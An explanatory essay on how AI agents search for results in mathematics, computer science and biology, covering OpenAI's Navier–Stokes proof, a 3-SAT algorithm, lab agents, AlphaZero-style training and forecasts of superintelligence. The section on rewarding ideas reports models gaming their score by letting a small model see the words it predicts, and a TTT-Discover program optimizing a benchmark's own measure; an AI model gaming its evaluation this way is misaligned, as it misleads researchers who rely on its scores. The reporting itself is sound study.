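The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or whether part of the fluid can speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blowup. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them settles it. Versions A and B require a proof that a flow with no outside force stays smooth, while C and D require a proof that a flow under a smooth outside force can break down.

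OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of versions C and D of the problem on 8 September and described how OpenAI's agents had found it. A week earlier, OpenAI's researchers had heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones, assigning versions A and B of Navier–Stokes to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.

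The researchers also tried some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup in those equations. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

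The successful group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

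### Why this was not blind search

Brute-force search could cover very little with 130 billion tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token strings, and writing them all out takes 20 billion tokens, so the agents could have done it six times. Writing out all 10¹⁵ three-token strings takes 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 23,000 times as many as the agents produced, and a proof like this one is thousands of tokens long.

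As with random typing, though, most of that advantage comes from writing grammatically. A stricter baseline allows only sensible steps. Suppose an argument has just ten sensible continuations at each point, and each takes ten tokens to write. Then 130 billion tokens would be enough to write out every line of argument to a depth of ten steps, but not eleven. The agents must have skipped nearly all the sensible continuations too.

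Scale still helped in at least two ways. OpenAI didn't have to guess which version of the problem had a solution, because it had enough compute to try them all. Working on four versions takes at most four times as much compute as working on the right one, so this replaced up to 2 bits of guidance. Scale also helps when there are many possible lines of attack. If each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of success, at least one of 1,000 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 10,000 almost always will.

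The real attempts weren't independent, since the agents shared results and may have pursued the same ideas, as Ahmad's 936 agents did. OpenAI also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway through. It hasn't published a comparison run with fewer agents or without sharing, so nobody can tell how many of the 10,000 agents it needed.

The work was expensive by the standards of mathematics. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all its problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

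### Where the guiding idea came from

People found the approach that led to the proof. Scientific American explains that most experts leave the outside force out of the equations because they assume it doesn't affect whether a flow blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that including the force might be the way to make a flow blow up.

Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method builds an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combines them into a single flow that blows up. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations. But the combined force was rough, and the Clay problem requires a smooth one, so they still needed layers whose forces would add up smoothly. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's agents and a rival team both relied heavily on this method, and that both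 appear to have completed the missing step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

The rival team was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but did this in a private capacity. They had spent about a year extending the Madrid method using language models from both companies. In August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. Quomodocumque's *Finite-time blowup*, a blog post from the night they announced it, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought their method was in principle not far from Navier–Stokes.

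The rumor that prompted OpenAI's effort was about the pair, though it exaggerated what they had solved. Buckmaster had kept his drafts in Codex, and he publicly questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from them. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was released, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It first said it couldn't rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

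The agents weren't searching blindly, whether they read the Madrid papers in their copy of the internet, absorbed the approach in training, or worked it out themselves. The dispute is about who should get the credit. The published papers alone could explain the general approach, but not the missing step, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa hadn't found it.

The rumor was also a form of guidance, since it suggested that current models could solve problems like these. Willison compares this with computer security, where news that a program has an unpatched flaw can be enough to make someone set agents looking for it. OpenAI might not have spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes that week without some reason to expect success.

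### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

A month later OpenAI released results from a search across many problems, rather than one that sent thousands of agents to a single problem. It gave an internal model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of those tried.

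OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. The model may well try and abandon many approaches in three hours, so some of the search now happens within its reasoning. But a blind search would have almost no chance of solving even one open problem in that time.

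The 9% includes partial progress, so the share of problems solved outright is lower. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours because they contained errors. OpenAI has supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, but people have to read the rest.

The most useful figure in the release is the number of problems tried, which an earlier release lacked. In August 2026 OpenAI had published solutions to ten older problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* valued the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000. Willison, in a post on those results that month, took this to be the cost of each problem and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. If the model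 failed on nine problems for every one it solved, each solution cost about $20,000.

A search across thousands of problems also tends to find the ones that were easier than they looked. Scientific American writes that the model behind one of OpenAI's proofs combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, suggests that once a problem has a reputation for being hard, experts and students may spend less time on it. A model that attempts every problem on a list does so regardless of their reputations. The 9% may therefore partly reflect how many open problems people had neglected.

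### Fourteen million tokens for 3-SAT

Anthropic has described how one result, on the 3-SAT problem, was produced in enough detail to compare it with the Navier–Stokes run. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can be given values that meet every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Brute-force search tries all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

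Cleverer methods existed, but their worst-case running time still grew exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this was unavoidable, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. More exactly, it held that every algorithm needs at least about 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed that the hypothesis was true.

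Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Here o(n) means an exponent that grows more slowly than n, such as the square root of n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with 14 million output tokens and no human input, and Anthropic has a version of the result in Lean. Its researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper easier to follow. OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time.

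The Navier–Stokes run used about 9,000 times as many tokens. Fourteen million tokens wouldn't be enough to list one in a thousand of the possible two-token strings, so volume alone explains even less here. As with the August results, the total computation used in the search also depends on how many other runs failed. "No human input" refers to the run itself, but the paper cites 92 earlier works, including recent human research on related questions, and the hypothesis was already a famous target.

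A well-guided search can produce an algorithm that is itself brute force for practical purposes. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every assignment until a 3-SAT problem has 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, far more than any computer could store. The result changes the theory of what is possible, but it won't help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem faster.

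Anthropic has published more about the failures in another run. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unsolved. Anthropic says the model first tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. The whole effort used 31 million tokens and led to a new lower bound on a related quantity.

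Sumner's other messages were mostly encouragement like "keep going". Anthropic adds that the model checked the result by having copies of itself look for counterexamples, prove the bound again from scratch, and search 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. A smaller number of deeper attempts succeeded where 650 quick ones had failed. But the model had set out to prove the hypothesis and proved a bound instead, and a search that can change its goal has more chances to succeed.

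### Tao's two assessments

In January 2026, OpenAI and a startup called Harmonic announced that their systems had together solved one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Other mathematicians noticed that the solution resembled earlier human work. Metz recalls in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that Tao compared the technology at the time to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test" but lacks a deep understanding.

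The remark came months before the Navier–Stokes proof, the October manuscripts and the 3-SAT algorithm, so it can't be a judgment of them. It also wasn't a charge of brute force, because a student who has memorized everything has an excellent prior and may need very few guesses to get through a test.

By September Tao had a different concern. He told Metz that mathematicians learn from the effort of solving a problem, and that using AI is like having "machines that can lift weights for you at the gym". He also compared OpenAI to a guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall, which has some value, but then everyone takes that path and spends less time looking for others. These worries are about what people will stop learning, and they would apply equally to a machine that understood mathematics perfectly.

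### When a trial takes weeks

Generating many ideas is much less useful in a laboratory than in mathematics. Suppose one in 100 of an agent's hypotheses is true and a laboratory has time to test five. If it picks five at random, it has about a 5% chance of finding a true one, whether the agent wrote 100 hypotheses or 100,000. In mathematics, a fast enough check would find all 1,000 true ideas among the 100,000. The laboratory can improve its chances only by choosing better hypotheses to test. If one in three of the agent's top-ranked hypotheses is true, testing five of them gives an 87% chance of finding at least one true one.

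Slow trials also give an agent fewer chances to learn. An experiment that takes six weeks can be run eight or nine times a year, while autoresearch runs 12 experiments an hour. An agent that needs 50 results before it starts to guess well would have them in just over four hours with autoresearch, but would need almost six years with six-week experiments.

Ross King and colleagues worked on this problem long before language models, and in 2004 described a robot that planned and ran experiments on yeast. They compared three ways of choosing the next experiment, taking the price of the chemicals into account. One was to choose the experiment that would best separate the remaining hypotheses for its price. This method cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The result is the opposite of what Dubova and colleagues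 found in their simulation, probably because the robot already had a good list of hypotheses and only had to eliminate the wrong ones.

King's group followed this with Adam, which in 2009 became known as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Biologists knew that yeast carries out certain chemical reactions, but not which genes make the enzymes responsible. Adam looked for yeast genes that resembled genes known to make those enzymes in other organisms. It then grew yeast with a suspected gene missing and measured how the growth changed. It made 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, tested them all, and found support for 12 that had no previous evidence.

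Yeast has about 6,000 genes. If one gene codes for each enzyme, a blind guess is right once in 6,000 times, and a success rate of 12 in 20 amounts to nearly 12 bits of guidance. Most of that guidance came from the gene databases and the model of yeast chemistry that people had given Adam. Its makers had also chosen the question and how to answer it, leaving the robot to choose the hypotheses and experiments. Adam could also start about a thousand growth tests a day, a rate that few kinds of biology allow.

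### Five explanations and three drugs

Google's AI co-scientist, described in a 2026 paper in *Nature*, uses language models to generate hypotheses, which Adam did with databases. Some of its agents propose the hypotheses, and others criticize and rank them over several rounds. The final list is short enough for a laboratory to test.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives two examples. In one, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to an AI system. Two days later it returned five ranked explanations. The first was the team's own, that the bacteria use tails taken from viruses to reach new host species.

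The system ranked the right explanation first among its five guesses, which is very good guidance, but Penadés had supplied some of that guidance by stating the problem well. His team had also published a paper in 2023 about how these genetic elements take tails from viruses, so a large part of the answer was already in print. The system only proposed the explanation, which was convincing because the team had already spent years confirming it in the laboratory.

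In the second example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He picked two candidates, and the system picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the system's three blocked the scarring. This is weak evidence that the system chooses better, because only five drugs were tested. If all five had been equally likely to work and two did, both would have been among the system's three picks 30% of the time.

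Researchers can test more candidates where laboratories can handle many at once. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude designed small proteins to attach to particular larger ones, as many medicines do. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 target proteins with usable measurements.

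Hardly any random proteins would have bound to the targets, so the search was very far from blind. But Claude used specialist protein-design programs that people built and researchers already use. Without a control, the 27% measures Claude and its tools together. A useful control would have a person or a simple script run the same programs on the same targets.

### The 950-agent enzyme search

The largest use of agents in biology so far comes from Anthropic's laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that Claude agents searched the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria and found an unfamiliar group of enzymes. The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which copy RNA into DNA. Repeated stretches of DNA beside the enzymes' genes resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

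About 950 agents took part. Anthropic attributes the find to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". People set up the program, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) notes that human scientists did all the laboratory work.

This project combined cheap trials with expensive ones. A computer can scan a DNA database for an odd pattern at little cost, so hundreds of agents can follow up hundreds of leads. To find out what an enzyme does, somebody has to make it and experiment on it. Anthropic has results from the database searches, but the function of the enzymes is still unknown. The number of agents is little evidence of how well they guessed. To judge that, a reader would need to know how many candidate systems the agents proposed, how many the laboratory tested, how many of those held up, and whether the agents or the scientists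 chose which to test.

Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the novelty of the find is also in dispute. A biologist in Copenhagen says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. Two groups often find the same thing independently, so this doesn't mean the agents copied anything, but it does suggest that specialists already considered this part of the search space promising.

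### Validation as the bottleneck

Borrowing from Popper, Google DeepMind's researchers call AI agents "conjecture machines". The agents can easily produce many guesses, but refuting most of them still takes equipment, staff and time. The researchers think this gap between guessing and testing is widening in most fields.

They have an interest in the matter, since DeepMind is one of several companies investing in automated laboratories, but the arithmetic supports them. Suppose a project spends 10 weeks finding a hypothesis and 40 weeks testing it. If an agent produces the hypothesis instantly, the project gets only 20% shorter. An agent can save more time if its guesses are good enough to make some tests unnecessary. Penadés thinks his team would have saved years if it had started with the system's first suggestion.

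A bad guess also does more harm here. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the work on the co-scientist, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole proposal, and that it can take an expert to notice it. He wants models to provide confidence estimates, as AlphaFold does for each part of a predicted protein. A laboratory that can test only five hypotheses would benefit more from reliable confidence estimates than from another thousand hypotheses.

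Automated laboratories can make experiments cheaper, as Adam did for yeast. But they are expensive to build and suit only some fields, and cells still take time to grow. A new catalyst that scores well in a computer search by a system such as AlphaEvolve remains a candidate until somebody makes and tests it.

Mathematics has its own bottleneck, human readers. Thang Luong, who led the work on DeepMind's proof-writing agent Aletheia, expects "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to understand it. The first machine-written proof Buckmaster received from Alpöge was correct, but he described it as the most horrendous he had ever read.

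Easy checking also helps improve the system that proposes answers. Metz explains that reinforcement learning in mathematics relies on thousands of problems with clear right and wrong answers. Researchers in a wet laboratory can't check thousands of answers in a day, so the fields that most need good guesses produce the least data for training a system to make them.

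## Whether learned search can keep gaining on human researchers

Chess is the best precedent for a machine that learns where to look because, unlike in laboratory science, a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. *Search-contempt* (2025) recounts that programmers had to write chess knowledge by hand into such programs, including Stockfish, which later became the strongest. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish after starting with only the rules.

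### What AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, or 875 times as many, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). With a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the other 72. It judged each position with a neural network running on specialized chips, so it didn't necessarily use less computing than Stockfish. Stockfish's search was also heavily guided, so the ratio of 875 doesn't measure AlphaZero's guidance in bits.

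AlphaZero's network gives each legal move a probability and predicts who will win. The program then looks ahead, starting with the moves given the highest probabilities, and usually ranks the moves better than the network did. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities match the better ranking and its prediction matches the result of the game. The next search starts from the improved network, and the cycle repeats.

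The cycle needs many games, about 44 million in nine hours of training according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). *Search-contempt* estimates that generating so many costs millions of dollars.

Even a trained network plays much better if it also searches. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small program in the same way for two and a half days. On a rating scale based on Stockfish, it reached 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. In theory, that gap means the searching version would outscore the other by nearly 10,000 to 1. Stockfish already relied on search, and its developers added a small neural network in version 12. Version 12 was stronger than version 11, even though *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its speed as 4.6 million positions a second, compared with 7.5 million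 for version 11.

Research agents can't easily copy this method. AlphaZero could look ahead without playing a move because it knew the rules of chess exactly, but researchers are still trying to find out the rules that govern a training run or a living cell. Experiment scores are also noisy, unlike the result of a chess game. AlphaZero practiced on the same game it would later play, but a research problem only needs to be solved once, so an agent would have to practice on other problems. Experiments are also slow. At 12 an hour, autoresearch would take about 420 years to run 44 million, the number of chess games AlphaZero played in training.

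### Rewarding ideas that work

The most direct way to imitate AlphaZero is to test a model's ideas and reward it for the good ones. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B, an open model, in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. The model proposed changes to a program that trains a small language model, an automated system wrote the code, and each idea got 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The reward was 1 divided by the small model's loss (its prediction error on validation text), or 0 if the code failed.

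Over 68 rounds of training, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round did not improve. The ideas also became much less varied. More of them made one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard layer for another or averaging the model's weights over several points in training. The number of these rose from 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start to 119 by the end.

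The collapse makes sense because training optimized the average reward. The unchanged program had a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307, and the best idea in the study reached a loss of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. If an ambitious idea would earn 0.318 but its code crashes nine times in ten, its average reward is only 0.032, so training pushes the model toward dull ideas that always run. A laboratory would gladly accept nine crashes to get one record result. Si and colleagues found that ideas which followed longer reasoning failed more often, and that the model's reasoning got shorter during training. They tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the early rounds.

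The models also gamed the score. During development, they repeatedly changed the small model's attention mechanism in a way that let it see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues had to write a new scoring function to prevent this. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes a related failure in agents that edit code, which come to favor edits that reliably improve the score even when they don't improve the system.

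Si and colleagues got better results when they gave stronger models the findings of earlier experiments instead of updating the weights. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Human contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun had already cut it to about 2.1 minutes, though they had spent much longer building on one another's records.

### Training a model on one problem

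A laboratory that wants one record-breaking answer can reward the best attempt instead of the average. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe a method called TTT-Discover that keeps training a model while it works on a single problem. The model makes 512 attempts, learns from their scores, and repeats this 50 times, for about $500 per problem. If R is an attempt's score, training maximizes

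log E[e^(βR)]

where E is the average over attempts. A larger β puts more emphasis on the best ones. Suppose 99 attempts score 1 and one scores 2. With β = 5, the best attempt gets 60% of the total weight in training. Weighting each attempt in proportion to its score would give it 2%.

One of the problems was to write a fast GPU program for a calculation used in AlphaFold. Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered, using the same number of attempts each time.

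| Version | Fastest program found (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |
| Training that rewards the average | 1,986 |
| Reuse of earlier programs, no training | 2,061 |
| Training, no reuse of earlier programs | 5,274 |
| Neither training nor reuse | 5,352 |

Training the model barely helped unless it could also build on its earlier programs, much as AlphaZero's network needs search. These results come from single runs, but the largest differences are far too big to be explained by noise.

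The advantage over plain sampling was smaller elsewhere. On a problem Erdős posed in 1955 about sets of numbers, TTT-Discover lowered the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. The same model without further training reached 0.380906 in 25,600 attempts, so sampling alone achieved more than a third of the improvement. On another GPU task, TTT-Discover's programs were no faster than the best human-written one.

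Training on one problem can also narrow the search. *CURIO* (2026) compares TTT-Discover with a version that adds a reward for curiosity, and finds that training on the task's score alone produced less varied code on both problems it plots. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that gains peaked after one or two training steps and then reversed. That study used ordinary reinforcement learning and only 320 attempts, so it doesn't contradict TTT-Discover's results. But it suggests that the method depends on a large budget and a suitable objective.

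TTT-Discover needs a score that improves gradually, because a model can't learn from attempts that all score zero. It can also fit that score too closely. In one biology task, which involved cleaning up noisy data on gene activity, the winning program included steps that directly optimized the benchmark's own measure. Eric Sun, the MIT biologist who reviewed it, warned that such gains may not lead to new biological insight. The model also learns only about the problem it is working on, so TTT-Discover doesn't accumulate research taste from one problem to the next.

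### Predicting results before running the experiment

An agent that could predict experimental results would have something like AlphaZero's ability to look ahead. In 2025 that ability seemed a long way off. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models such as o3 did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better, unless they had special training.

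Current models can often predict whether a change will help before anyone tests it. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, then asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, running only the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea on the list. However, its accuracy depends heavily on the task, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

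Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimates large effects. Opus 5.5 predicted 0.61 units of change for each unit of actual change. Some underestimation is appropriate, because an uncertain forecaster should shrink its predictions toward the average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would predict 0.49 units, so Opus 5.5's predictions are slightly too extreme. Still, any forecaster this uncertain will predict only a moderate improvement from a breakthrough idea.

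Records of past experiments help a model more than extra reasoning does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiment records from nine research projects. They measured how well a model ranked untried changes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no better than chance. On one project, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the score from 0.61 to 0.65. Keeping effort low but adding records of past experiments to the prompt raised it to 0.89. With the same budget of 24 experiments, agents given records from other projects also found changes that were 11.6% better than those found by agents that started without records.

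But experience from other projects can mislead. Versions of an optimizer called Muon had usually helped elsewhere, so a simple statistical method that copied the results of similar experiments predicted a gain on Karpathy's nanochat. The score got worse because nanochat already used Muon. The language model had correctly predicted this without any records. And an agent that never runs the experiments it expects to fail can't find out where its expectations are wrong, as happened to Dubova's simulated scientists.

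### Learning what scientists value

Some ideas are impractical to test thousands of times, so researchers have also tried training models on human judgments. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as the measure of those judgments. They paired papers from the same field and period, making about 720,000 pairs, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. An answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order was reversed. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-weight model from 70% to 83%, and it did equally well on papers published after its training period. GPT-5.4, a much larger model without this training, scored 82%.

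Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose ideas, which evaluators rated as having more potential than the untrained model's. But these ratings don't show whether the ideas work, and citations are easy to game. A paper on a fashionable topic will collect citations whether or not it is right. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) cites earlier findings that citation counts reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories more than the quality of the research.

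Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the ratings they had collected from scientists. It predicted those ratings up to 27% better than the leading judge models, and its predictions agreed with reviewers' ratings more than the reviewers agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a model can learn scientists' preferences. But a model trained on these ratings may also learn the scientists' caution about novel ideas.

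### Why machines might pull ahead

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* argues that people build research intuition slowly, through experience, while a model can read countless papers and may notice patterns in the results that people miss.

Machines can also share experience in ways people can't. The experiments that Wang and colleagues collected used 171,862 GPU hours, or nearly 20 years on a single GPU. Any copy of a model can read a large set of records of such experiments in minutes, including the failures, which human researchers often don't share. A thousand copies could run experiments in parallel and all learn from the results, though they may all make the same mistakes.

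Finally, Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models' experimental taste may so far have improved as a side effect of general training. If so, progress could speed up once developers train for it directly. Newer models already make better use of long runs. On TasteVal, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved in the last quarter of the computing budget, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### Why the gains might slow

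More trials help only if someone can pay for them. Si and colleagues ran about 8,700 ideas in their longest training run, which comes to 29,000 GPU hours if every idea used its full 25 minutes. AlphaZero learned from 5,000 times that number of games. Experiments at the scale of a leading AI company cost far more, and experiments in a biology laboratory would be slower still.

Examples of deep discovery are also scarce. A model can read millions of papers, but few of them changed a field, and most describe the idea that worked without the months of failed attempts before it. Reinforcement learning could make up for this by letting the model generate its own examples. So far that has worked best where somebody has already defined the problem and how to score solutions.

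Researchers have barely measured how well AI chooses research problems. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models 80 choices between two directions for a research project, one of which the project's authors had recommended. The models chose the authors' direction in 45% to 68% of cases, counting a choice only if it stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped. In a pilot with ten people on some of the same choices, 61% of answers matched the authors' recommendation, but this figure isn't directly comparable because the people didn't have to answer consistently in both orders. Nobody knows whether the authors' direction was better, and Trehan and Chopra don't treat it as the right answer, so their test shows which directions models prefer but can't show whether those preferences are good.

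The objection most relevant to the trend comes from Cunningham and Shetty, who argue that much of the agents' progress comes from shallow optimization, such as tuning settings and adapting known methods. They compare the agents to an orchard robot that has become faster at picking the low apples but can't reach any higher. Jaffe and Sherburn see the same pattern in their own results and accept that progress may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

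Results from Chi and colleagues suggest that agents still have far to go in improving training algorithms themselves. In 124 of 290 attempts, the agent left the project worse off. The average attempt closed only about 7% of the gap between the original algorithm's score and a perfect score. A perfect score may be impossible, though, and the test included no human contestants.

These objections are stronger against the claim that machines will soon make deep discoveries unaided than against the claim that they will search more efficiently than people. The experts on TasteVal also relied on known methods, and the best models matched their results with less computing. If most research is careful tuning and recombination, a machine could outperform most researchers without ever producing an idea like Planck's.

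### A multiplier of 37 or 4

How far agents get ahead depends a great deal on which trend continues. Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 on TasteVal. If the multiplier doubles every d months, then after m months it is

2.3 × 2^(m/d)

The table uses the recent doubling time of 3 months, the two ends of its 95% interval, and the older rate of 14 months.

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 12 months |
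|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | 27 | 307 |
| 3 months | 9.2 | 37 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 12 |
| 14 months | 3.1 | 4.2 |

An agent with a multiplier of 37 would need about 65 minutes of computing to match what the best expert did in 40 hours, and one with a multiplier of 4.2 would need about nine and a half hours. Both would be useful, but only the first would transform research within a year.

A multiplier can't double forever on a given task, because even an agent that chose perfectly would have to run one experiment to produce its answer. If that experiment takes two hours, the agent needs at least two hours to match the expert's 40-hour result, so its multiplier can't exceed 20. This limit is higher for harder problems.

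The models have improved more slowly at predicting the scores of TasteVal experiments. If that trend continues, they won't close 90% of the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction until around October 2030. Either good prediction matters less to the multiplier than one might expect, or the three-month trend won't last.

### Forecasts that depend on research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, models AI progress as depending heavily on how quickly AI systems gain research taste. Better taste speeds up AI research, which produces systems with better taste. If this loop is strong enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even if only taste improves. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

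Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into this model. They measured taste against a general index of AI capability and found that the multiplier now doubles with every 4.6 points on the index, while Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings used about 8 points.

| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
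| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They describe these figures as "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the recent trend continues, and that what holds for small tasks on one GPU also holds for huge experiments on thousands. It also assumes that the skills TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast. If those skills improve more slowly, the figures are upper limits.

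Jaffe and Sherburn also tried their trend in Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff and colleagues' economic model of when AI progress could sustain itself. If AI is in charge of every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress could sustain itself under most of the model's plausible settings. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, it could do so only under the more favorable half of those settings, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. How much work people keep therefore matters about as much as how fast taste improves.

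The AI Futures Project has since changed its forecast. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected a "superhuman AI researcher" soonest, gave a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. The term means a system so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected such a system to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

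The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI speeds up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Other researchers, including Ege Erdil, expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

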